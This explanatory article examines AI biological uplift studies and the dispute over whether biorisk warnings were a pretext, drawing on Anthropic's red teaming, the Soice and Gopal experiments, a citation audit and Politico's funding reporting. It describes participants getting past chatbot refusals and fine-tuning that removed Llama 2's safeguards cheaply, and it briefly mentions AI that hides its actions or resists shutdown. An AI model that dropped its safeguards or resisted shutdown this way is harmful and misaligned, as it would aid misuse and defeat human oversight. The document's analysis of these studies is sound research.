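# AI Biological Uplift Studies and the Charge That Biorisk Was a Pretext

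## What the dispute is about

AI biological uplift studies are experiments that measure how much a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, helps people with tasks involved in making a biological weapon, or with harmless tasks that resemble them. Researchers began running them in 2023, when AI companies and biosecurity specialists were warning that chatbots might soon give dangerous scientific help to people with little training. Many of those who gave the warning wanted governments to test powerful models before release. Many also feared that a future AI could escape human control and cause human extinction.

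Critics said there was little evidence for the warnings that AI models could help people make biological weapons. Some added that advocates emphasized this threat because lawmakers would act on it, when their real concern was human extinction. In early 2024, the first controlled studies found no significant help from the models, and both sides had to decide what that implied. The dispute is about both how much danger the models add and why people said they were dangerous, and answering one question settles very little about the other.

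Advocates use a biorisk framing when they argue for AI safety rules mainly by pointing to the danger of AI-assisted biological attacks. The pretext charge is that they wanted these rules for another reason, chiefly fear of human extinction, and used the biological danger to win them.

### The basic concepts

Uplift is how much better someone performs a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in its March 2025 post *Strategic warning for AI risk* that its newest model gave some uplift to novices (people without training in the relevant biology) on a weapons-related task, but that even the best plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A person can therefore get uplift and still be unable to do the task. The type of task also matters, because planning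 studies score written plans or answers, while wet-lab trials test people at a laboratory bench. Someone who writes a better plan may still lack the laboratory skills to carry it out.

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. A chatbot that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds close to none. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six questions for assessing marginal risk: what the threat is, how large it would be without the model, what defences exist, what the model adds, how easily society could defend against the added risk, and which assumptions the answer rests on. They judged six of seven misuse studies incomplete by this standard, but noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Uplift is only one part of the assessment, because a model could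 double novices' scores on a laboratory task and still add little danger if novices cannot get the materials.

RAND (2024), an American research institute, gave some teams a language model plus the internet and others only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference between their attack plans. Such a null result does not rule out a real difference, because a small study has low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Ten tosses, for example, will seldom reveal that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) makes this criticism of the early uplift studies and adds that the participants may not have been representative.

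An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2, is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer cannot take the weights back or see what people do with a copy on their own machines. Concerns about biology are therefore especially persuasive in arguments over open models, since a company can still add a filter to a chatbot that runs on its own servers.

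Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's future. In this dispute it means the risk from AI that escapes human control, such as a system that hides what it is doing, resists shutdown and eventually can't be stopped. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time. A biological attack planned with a chatbot doesn't require AI to escape control, because a person carries out the attack and uses the AI as a tool.

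### How biorisk became an argument for rules

Sandbrink (2023), an Oxford researcher, set out an early version of the case that June in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. He distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that help to design proteins and other agents. He argued that design tools increase the worst harm an expert could do, while language models reduce the skill a beginner needs. Much of his evidence was historical. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried to make biological weapons and apparently failed in part because it lacked know-how, some of which a chatbot might now supply. He left open whether written instructions could replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained by working in a lab. His proposals included mandatory evaluation of models before release and possible limits on publishing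 their weights, so the biological argument was linked to calls for regulation from early on.

The following month Anthropic reported a test of its own in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). During six months of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of the company's model. They used a private interface without the monitoring that covers public users. They found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, rarely in most areas and more often in a few, and that larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone and do things they otherwise couldn't. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast",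 and expected serious risk in two to three years rather than five or more.

Outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for all of this, because the company withheld the details as too sensitive. That is a fair reason, and withholding details is the usual response to an information hazard, meaning true information whose publication could help someone do harm. Anthropic's list of experiments it still wanted to run included measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine, which is the central question in the dispute. In July 2023 the claim about the internet was based on expert judgement, and Anthropic published no measurement to support it.

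A day before the post appeared, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the same findings to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he grouped the risks of AI by when he expected them. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already present. Large-scale misuse of science, especially biology, would come in two to three years. Loss of control over autonomous systems, which could threaten humanity as a whole, was further off. He wanted the senators to concentrate on biology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reports that this was because the middle period had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

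Amodei claimed that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that the models of 2025 or 2026 would fill in all of them, unless someone put guardrails in place. The extrapolation relied on the growth of computing. He roughly estimated that the number of chips used in training grew by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms about doubled each year. Multiplied together, these come to somewhere between a sixfold and a twentyfold increase each year. He gave the public no data on how fast growth in computing turns into usable help for a would-be attacker, though he offered senators a private briefing.

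The rules he asked for covered more than biology. He wanted Congress to require safety tests for all new models, during training and before release, with priority given to biology and other national security dangers. He said the same tests could also cover bias, misinformation, copyright and a system's ability to escape control. He added that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

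Amodei's warning spread, sometimes in altered form. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added in its headline that the AI could cause human extinction, combining two dangers that Amodei had kept separate. In December 2023, *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) described the firm's biological testing of language models to a Senate forum with "Doomsday Scenarios" in its title. AI companies also addressed the subject in their own rules. Anthropic later observed that every safety framework from a leading AI developer mentions biological risk, and acknowledged that a reader might wonder why, since these are general-purpose systems.

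### Five accusations that people run together

The dispute over biorisk contains at least five claims, which can blur together. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the latest predictions of doom from AI were accurate, a ploy to raise a company's value before a share listing, or a distraction from other complaints about the industry. She guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle, but these are separate claims with no middle between them, and several can be true at once.

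The simplest version of the charge is that the warnings were mistaken. This is true only if the models add no meaningful danger, and that depends heavily on when the models were released. Anthropic said that the effect in 2023 was small and would grow, so a null result with a 2023 model is consistent with its statement. Only evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026 could refute the forecast.

Other critics accept that there was some danger but say that advocates exaggerated it. Judging this charge requires comparing what advocates said with what they knew at the time. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that checks the sources behind a policy paper on open models, takes roughly this position. It argues that Anthropic's statements are some evidence, but too little to justify a ban because nobody outside the company can see what they are based on. The charge could be right even if the models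 later turned out to be dangerous, since advocates could still have claimed more than they knew.

A funder can also skew a body of research without anyone lying. The same essayist says that nearly all the weak papers in the sample received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. That money skewed the research only if it changed which questions researchers asked or which answers were published. A shared funder is a reason to check for this, but the same pattern would appear if the foundation had sought out people who were already worried.

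Strictly speaking, the pretext charge is about sincerity. It is true only if advocates did not believe in the biological danger, or believed in it but were not motivated by it. Good evidence would be private messages that contradict public statements, demands for rules that do nothing about biology, or a complete lack of interest when the evidence about biology changed. A laboratory result on its own is evidence about models, not about advocates' motives.

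Finally, some critics say that AI companies wanted protection from competitors. Mandatory testing costs money, and a limit on open-weight models would remove rivals that give their models away. The accusation is true only if a company sought the rules in order to gain that advantage. Amodei's proposals would have bound Anthropic too, but this is weaker evidence against the accusation than it seems, because a rich company can pay for tests that would bankrupt a small one. The accusation does not apply to academics and charities with nothing to sell.

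These claims are independent of one another. For example, an advocate can be sincere but wrong, and a company can have a selfish motive for giving a correct warning.

### When a reason is a pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that is not the speaker's real reason. For example, an employer uses a pretext when they sack a union organiser for lateness but ignore lateness in everyone else. People usually have more than one reason for what they do, and leaving one unmentioned does not make the other a pretext. Parents may forbid a motorbike both because they fear a crash and because they cannot afford it. If they mention only the crash, they have chosen which reason to emphasise, but their fear is still real.

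A person may fear both an engineered epidemic and an AI that escapes control. If the biological danger disappeared, they would still want AI regulation because of the other fear, so their continued support would not show that biorisk was a pretext. A better test is whether they would still want action on AI and biology if they stopped worrying about extinction. If they would, biology is one of their real reasons, even if it is the smaller one.

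Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee is strong evidence of a biorisk framing but weak evidence of a pretext, because he was open about his wider purpose. He named existential risk, told the senators that he had signed a public statement about it, and then said that such distant dangers were hard to make policy for. He wrote that it might be best to approach them "indirectly by addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice ...". A critic can fairly read this as an admission that rules about biology were meant to serve two purposes. Anthropic's post says that the methods would also help with longer-term problems such as deception by AI systems. But the testimony doesn't prove that Amodei was sincere, since someone with a concealed motive could have written the same pages.

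### From mid-2023 to late 2026

Sandbrink, Anthropic and Amodei made their case in the summer of 2023. That October, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, but his successor cancelled the rule before it took effect. RAND and OpenAI published their null results in early 2024. In the spring of 2025 an OpenAI model beat 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. During that year, according to Bengio and colleagues, several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. In February 2026 Transformer reported a wet-lab trial with 153 novices in which models from mid-2025 gave no significant help. Later that year Anthropic wrote in *Improving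 Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that one of its newest models "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. In September Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted since December 2025. By the end of the autumn the United States had new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Britain had also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

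## Early tests without control groups, and the audit of their citations

Two papers from 2023 supplied most of the early experimental evidence that a chatbot could help someone cause a pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, of the MIT Media Lab and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, drafted both. Neither had a control group, meaning people who attempted the same task with the internet but no language model. In November 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, traced the biological footnotes of a prominent policy paper to their sources and concluded that the footnotes gave an illusion of evidence.

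### A classroom exercise and a hackathon

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described a one-hour exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. (Dual-use technology can serve either good or harmful ends.) Three groups of three to four people, none with graduate training in science, asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper is based on what the groups reported at the end of the hour. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might try to obtain them. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals.

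Soice and colleagues concluded from this that language models will make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. They described the test in their methods section as a "qualitative classroom exercise", without detailed records or repeated prompts, and acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process. They published anyway because the results worried them.

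Gopal and colleagues ran a more structured test that autumn, reported in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). At a hackathon, 17 participants with some university-level biology had one to three hours to work out how to obtain and release a virus from a historic pandemic. They put openly malicious questions to two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The "Base" version still had its safeguards, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) had removed them from the "Spicy" version. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots couldn't supply. The researchers marked each participant's chat log against a checklist, prepared beforehand, of the information a person would need.

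The Base version usually refused. The Spicy version gave some participants nearly everything on the checklist, and all but one said it was much more helpful than Base. Still, nobody produced a plan that the researchers judged completely feasible. In the researchers' own tests, the Spicy version could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. That is a large condition, because novices can't tell which answers are wrong.

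### What the missing group would have measured

The hackathon did compare a model with safeguards to the same model without them, and the paper is fairly strong on that question. It estimates that training a model like Llama 2 from scratch would cost an individual about $3 million to $6 million in rented computing, whereas removing the safeguards cost about $200. Anyone who argues that an open-weight model is safe because it refuses dangerous requests has to address those figures, which don't depend on what people can find with a search engine.

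Uplift depends on how many similar people would have succeeded without the model. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that 12 of the 17 participants found a certain item on the checklist with the model's help. If 12 of 17 similar people would have found it with a search engine alone, the uplift on that item is zero. If only three would have, the uplift is large. If 15 would have, the model reduced the number who found it, which is plausible because Gopal and colleagues reported that participants lost considerable time to invented citations and facts. The hackathon result is consistent with all three possibilities, so it can't show how big the effect was or even whether it was positive.

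The checklist made the problem worse. The researchers had compiled it from scientific papers and online sources, so an expert could have found everything on it without a language model. The important question was how much of it a non-expert could have found in three hours without a model, and the study didn't test this. Students in the classroom exercise also had access to search engines while they used the chatbots, so some of what the groups reported may not have come from the chatbots.

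A test without a control group can still provide evidence against a danger. If the chatbots had produced only nonsense, that would have been decent evidence that the models of 2023 gave no uplift. Useful answers show only that uplift is possible, and confirming it requires a comparison with a control group. Both studies are reasonable as first screenings, but other people mistakenly cited the classroom exercise as if it had measured the danger.

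### Two tests for a footnote

1a3orn audited *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper argued that some models likely to appear soon may be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. It listed five kinds of misuse: influence operations, surveillance, scams, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. It also argued that developers can't make users of a published model install a fix. An audit of the biological footnotes therefore can't refute the whole paper, although biological and chemical weapons come first in its list of extreme misuse.

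In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn treated this one paper as representative of the evidence, saying that four people in AI policy had praised it. Commenters pointed out that all four were co-authors, and one co-author added that none of them had called the paper good. One commenter still thought the paper was a fair sample. Because the sample is so small, the audit is better read as a check on one influential chain of citations than as a survey of the field.

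The audit applies two tests. Under the principle of substitution, someone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons has to show that the models provide, or will provide, information that people can't easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Under the blocker principle, they also have to show that the lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn gave the example of the atomic bomb. The main difficulty in building one is getting refined uranium, so a government can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

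1a3orn illustrated the blocker principle by saying that if knowledge accounts for 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a weapon, a language model can remove only that 0.1 percent. This adds the obstacles together, but an attacker has to overcome every one of them, so it makes more sense to multiply the chances of overcoming each. If a group has a 10 percent chance of getting the knowledge right and, independently, a 1 percent chance of managing everything else, its chance of success is one in a thousand. A model that raises the first figure to 50 percent raises the chance of success to five in a thousand, which is five times as high but still small. The principle is sound in that the other obstacles limit how much danger a model can add, but knowledge can still matter when something else is harder.

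Seger and colleagues wrote that foundation models (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) may reduce the human expertise needed for dual-use research, and supported this with two citations, one of them to the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. That exercise had no internet-only group to test whether an ordinary search could substitute for the models, and Soice and colleagues didn't discuss how much of the information their students could have found that way. 1a3orn tried a handful of searches and reported that most of the alarming material was extremely easy to find. This is weak evidence too, since 1a3orn had read the paper and knew what to look for, but the burden of proof was on those making the claim.

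The citation also fails the blocker principle. Soice and colleagues wrote that their students lacked the skills for the laboratory work. They suggested that a person might have somebody else do it, but no one in the class tested whether that would work. So the exercise didn't measure whether missing information was what kept these students from making a weapon. The claim about expertise may well be true, but this source can't support it.

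### Where the footnotes led

The other citation for the same claim was to an article by Sandbrink, which made a historical argument about failed weapons programmes and included no experiment. He wrote that it "remains an open question" how much better language models are than search engines at teaching dual-use topics, and he called the risks still largely speculative. The GovAI paper cited his article in a footnote to a list of dangerous capabilities that advanced models "could possess". That sentence is also hedged, but readers will expect a citation there to lead to evidence, and Sandbrink's article only calls for research to collect it.

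Several of the citation trails also led back to the same classroom exercise. Sandbrink had relied on it for one of his points, as had a biosecurity statement that Seger and colleagues cited elsewhere in their paper. 1a3orn found it again in a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, as the source for a claim that chatbots can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. That claim goes well beyond the original, in which Soice and colleagues wrote that the chatbots had pointed to existing protocols and that the students had no time to ask a chatbot to walk them through one. A policymaker who met the same claim in four documents could easily have taken it for four pieces of evidence, although all four traced back to a single one-hour classroom exercise.

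The company documents held up only a little better. Seger and colleagues cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the statement that the model could re-engineer known harmful biochemical compounds. According to 1a3orn, the nearest passage in the report concerned compounds that were publicly available online, so it hardly shows that GPT-4 offered anything a user couldn't have found without it. Seger and colleagues also wrote that a tester had used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it to their house. 1a3orn checked the transcript and found that the target was similar to a cancer drug and that the tester had connected the model to four extra tools, including a literature search and a program for planning chemical syntheses, which a novice could not have done. 1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements above the other sources, even without the data behind them.

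Most of the cited authors hedged, but the hedges got lost as one document cited another. None of this required anyone to invent a finding. One commenter broadly accepted 1a3orn's criticism but thought it was overdone, because the GovAI paper made no strong claims about current models and a couple of misleading sentences are not a vast misrepresentation. That seems fair about the paper's text, though its footnotes are harder to defend.

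### The charge against Open Philanthropy

The audit ends with two hypotheses about the role of Open Philanthropy, which funded most of the relevant papers. In the first, the foundation was sincerely curious about whether open models increased the danger and paid for experiments to find out, but "through an unfortunate oversight" the experiments had no control groups and so could not answer the question. Policy papers then misrepresented the results. 1a3orn describes the spread of poorly justified concern as "due to no one's intent" only in this hypothesis.

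In the second hypothesis, the foundation wanted, and got, science just good enough for a footnote supporting a ban on open models that it already favoured. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie between the two hypotheses, and ended by doubting that research on the subject was "being aimed effectively at the truth". In the comments, 1a3orn said they had made the ending more tentative after criticism, and agreed that a version involving less intent was a reasonable middle position. The summary at the top was still harsher, with a demand that the foundation stop funding research that would give the same result whatever the facts were.

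The audit alleges skewed research, not fraud, and "due to no one's intent" is not 1a3orn's verdict. Even under the second hypothesis, nobody faked data, and everyone involved could have believed in the danger. The policy goal in that hypothesis is a ban on open-source AI. 1a3orn left open why anyone would want one, and did not claim that biology was a cover story for worries about human extinction.

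The footnotes don't show which of the two hypotheses is right, because a careless funder and a calculating one could both have produced them. One of the hackathon paper's authors replied that the team had discussed before the event whether to add a group with only a search engine, and "for various reasons, decided against it". The missing control in that study was therefore deliberate. The author didn't give the reasons, which may have been as ordinary as time and money, and nothing in the reply suggests that the funder had a say. Another commenter, who had spent a year and a half at an organisation that received money from the same foundation, could not recall being asked to work on anything specific, apart from one unrelated project.

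The complaint that the studies would always give the same result is partly right. If the chatbots had failed completely, both papers would have been much less alarming. But neither study could have shown that the models added nothing to what was already on the internet. And although no hackathon participant came up with a feasible plan, Gopal and colleagues still concluded that publishing the weights of future models would spread the ability to obtain weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to see what result, other than the participants learning nothing at all, would have led to a different conclusion.

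The two papers' policy recommendations are better evidence of motive than their methods are. Someone who uses biology as a pretext has no particular reason to ask for measures that help only with biology. Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to evaluate new models before release, but they also wanted developers to remove a small share of scientific publications from training data and every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. DNA screening would hinder even an attacker who had never used a chatbot, and it would do nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control. Gopal and colleagues proposed that developers who publish a model's weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for catastrophic damage and carry insurance against it, with premiums that depend on the model's biological abilities. They expected premiums to rise if other routes to catastrophe appeared,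 so the scheme reached beyond biology. Even so, both sets of proposals look like the work of people worried about pandemics.

1a3orn regarded compulsory insurance as effectively a ban. They argued that if the law in 1995 had required catastrophe insurance from everyone who released open-source software, almost no such software would exist today. A commenter who liked the proposal answered that insurance would be cheap for any demonstrably safe model. Who is right depends on whether a small developer could afford to demonstrate safety, and nobody in the discussion had figures for that.

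### Current models and future models

One of the hackathon paper's authors, speaking personally, conceded the main point about method in a reply to *Propaganda or Science*. The author agreed that a search-engine control group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one the paper did not show that the open models of the day significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team was considering adding one after the fact, the author said.

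In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, one of the paper's authors wrote that their central claim had never been that Llama 2 was more useful to an attacker than a search engine. They thought this likely, but were "quite uncertain" about how the model's helpfulness balanced against its mistakes. They were concerned about later models that would make fewer mistakes, and admitted that the paper had not distinguished clearly enough between those models and Llama 2. In *Public Weights?*, a personal post from 1 November 2023, a colleague at SecureBio liked several things about the paper but also found its intended message unclear.

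A critic in the forum thread asked why an argument about future models needed a small, uncontrolled experiment on a current one. The author who answered 1a3orn largely accepted the criticism, and said the paper might have made much the same case without the experiment. But the author explained that policymakers often fail to see that language models could assist non-experts, and that a report of experts getting useful answers from a chatbot would have made this less clear. The hackathon was therefore at least partly a demonstration for policymakers, and to that extent 1a3orn was right to call it advocacy, though the paper was open about this and ended with its policy recommendations.

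The argument about the future doesn't depend on the hackathon and should be answered separately. The SecureBio author argued that a language model is valuable as a cheap expert tutor rather than as a store of facts that appear nowhere else. The author challenged sceptics to bet that language models would have roughly no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years. Anyone who declined the bet would have to explain why weapons research should be the exception. 1a3orn replied that a model might speed up all laboratory work, much as spreadsheets had, and that this would probably be good for the world overall even if it also sped up a terrorist's work. They added that if making existing knowledge easier to use is enough to justify restrictions, someone could have made the same argument against Google.

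The comparison with Google shows that one needs to know how much easier the task becomes, and for whom. It doesn't show that the difference is small. Several commenters thought 1a3orn underrated small conveniences, because many would-be attackers are neither skilled nor persistent and give up at obstacles that a capable person would hardly notice. This is plausible, and a study with an internet-only group could test it.

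Others defended the GovAI paper by noting how limited its claims were. In a footnote to their recommendations, Seger and colleagues wrote that they did not consider existing models too risky and made no predictions about the next generation. They did not call for a ban on the open models then available, although some readers of the audit had supposed they did. They wanted developers to assess a model's risks before releasing it and to hold it back if the risks outweighed the benefits. They also warned that profit-seeking companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors, a warning that would be unusual in propaganda.

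1a3orn conceded that they should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought that the GovAI authors wanted it both ways. The footnote disclaims any prediction about the next generation, while an earlier section calls it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to make extreme risks real. The two statements are compatible, since a person can treat every gun as loaded without predicting that this one is. But a precautionary assumption doesn't need a footnote citing a classroom exercise, and the footnote makes the precaution look like a finding. Advocates were partly to blame for the confusion. One commenter was annoyed with critics for assuming that the warnings were about current chatbots, but also with people in AI safety who left it vague which models they meant, and thought it even worse if they did so on purpose.

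### Evidence too dangerous to publish

A SecureBio employee offered a different defence, based on information hazards. People who work on biological risk, the employee wrote, often base their views partly on things they can't share. If a researcher knows of a realistic way for an amateur to obtain a dangerous virus, publishing it to win an argument would be reckless. On this account, the public evidence looks thin because the most persuasive part is missing, and outsiders who judge the field by its papers will underestimate it. The employee also warned that people can misunderstand a secret example, and that secrecy makes such mistakes harder to catch.

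1a3orn agreed with much of this but drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that an organisation that wants laws passed on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence and funding. 1a3orn said it should publish its overall picture of the risk, say what findings would change its mind, and pay trusted critics to work with it on the evidence. The employee answered that democracies often make security law on the basis of information the public can't see, as with nuclear secrets and espionage. Another commenter responded by citing the weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

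This is a good defence of some of the gaps in these papers. Gopal and colleagues left out their detailed chat logs and blanked out the steps on their checklist, and few people would want those details published. They also offered to share further logs, case by case, with readers who had a legitimate interest, which allows a little of the outside scrutiny that 1a3orn had in mind.

But an information hazard can't explain a missing control group, because reporting how many people completed a task with a model and how many without one wouldn't help an attacker carry it out. The SecureBio author's reply supports this, since the team thought it could still run a search-engine group precisely because the paper had withheld the details. In the forum thread, the author who was unsure how Llama 2 compared with Google said that a controlled study RAND was already running might provide an answer.

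## Funding records and press reporting on motive

1a3orn could only guess at Open Philanthropy's motives from footnotes. Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, had more evidence: grants, staff placements, a private email and interviews with people who had worked alongside the foundation's grantees. His series ran from October to December 2023, so suspicion about motives was already in print when the first null results appeared soon after.

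The series is about effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many of its members came to see advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Bordelon that this network was distracting lawmakers from harm that AI already does, such as racial bias and loss of privacy, and protecting the leading AI companies from competitors. He presented engineered pandemics as one of the ways effective altruists expect AI to wipe out humanity. His articles therefore treat biology as part of the fear of extinction, and hardly at all as a cover for it, so using them to support the pretext charge requires a further inference.

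### Fellows in Senate offices

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Bordelon said the foundation had effectively created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each of them had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies working on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

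American law lets non-profits pay for such fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called the arrangement a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that new laws would regulate. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy.

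Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme had no policy goals of its own, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Levine would not say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since its first grant of about $3 million, and Zwetsloot did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

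Bordelon also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that is slightly at odds with these answers. According to the document, the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Advertising for people with those interests tends to attract them, even without a test of belief. The document is therefore decent evidence that the funder influenced which subjects the fellows cared about, but it is not evidence of whether the fellows gave senators their real reasons. The one biosecurity fellow whose work Bordelon could describe, in Senator Todd Young's office, had little to do with AI policy and mostly helped Young with his duties on a national commission on biotechnology.

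### The gifts to RAND

RAND received much larger sums as gifts for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company. The funders recorded most of the gifts in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation.

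| Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A training programme in technology policy, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security |
| May 2023 | $10 million, later listed as $14 million | Research on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and training people for that field |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for China studies, and the research fund |
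| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |

Bordelon reported the date and the lower figure for the biosecurity gift. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, which draws on tax filings, also shows a $10 million payment from Good Ventures in 2023. By May 2024, Open Philanthropy listed the gift at $14 million, probably because it had added money.

People have quoted different totals because they added up different gifts. Bordelon's figure of more than $15 million covers the April and May gifts. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican critic of RAND, later cited $16 million for work on AI, which matches the April and October gifts. The three 2023 gifts come to $26 million, counting the biosecurity money at its original amount, so both critics understated the total.

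Bordelon also described the April gift as money to research existential AI risk. Open Philanthropy did file it under its grant programme for "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", but Matheny chose broader uses, including a centre for China studies, which would be an odd choice for someone interested only in human extinction. Still, the foundation's stated reasons for the gift were mostly about Matheny himself, whose past work had impressed it. A funder can have a large influence by picking a person with known views, without ever telling him what to conclude. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that strict guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis, but he was responding to the charge that funders interfere directly, not that they exert influence through their choice of whom to fund.

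The biosecurity gift came through a separate programme headed by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, while Muehlhauser recommended the other three. The foundation therefore had people whose whole job was pandemics, which makes it less likely that its concern about biorisk was a pretext.

### The email about licensing

In April 2023, the month of the first gift, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott was promoting a plan for the government to license advanced AI. Bordelon's October article describes him as a well-known effective altruist. On 19 April he emailed the plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups that eBay's founder set up. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and that it was "not a RAND report". He asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Hiday confirmed the email's contents and said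 Alstott had wanted discretion because the document wasn't final.

This is the best document in the series because Alstott wrote the words and his employer confirmed them. It shows him lobbying for a strict law while trying to keep his name away from it in public. Hiday's explanation is plausible, since few people want an unfinished draft quoted against them, but a spokesman would probably have offered it whether or not it was true.

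However, the pretext charge requires evidence of a hidden motive, and the email is evidence only of a hidden document. Bordelon quoted the plan's aim, to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, but did not report whether the plan justified this by biological risk, extinction risk or something else. The email would be damning if Alstott had given the staffers a biological argument and told his allies that he didn't believe it. The policy itself did not stay secret for long, since by October Matheny had recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post.

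Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to licensing on other grounds. She told Bordelon that only a few companies could meet the requirements, so a licensing law would entrench them. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies in particular and so help smaller ones. Many of the experts Bordelon consulted disputed this. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing, which weakens the case that it was a plan to protect both companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it looked "like picking winners".

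### Alstott's testimony

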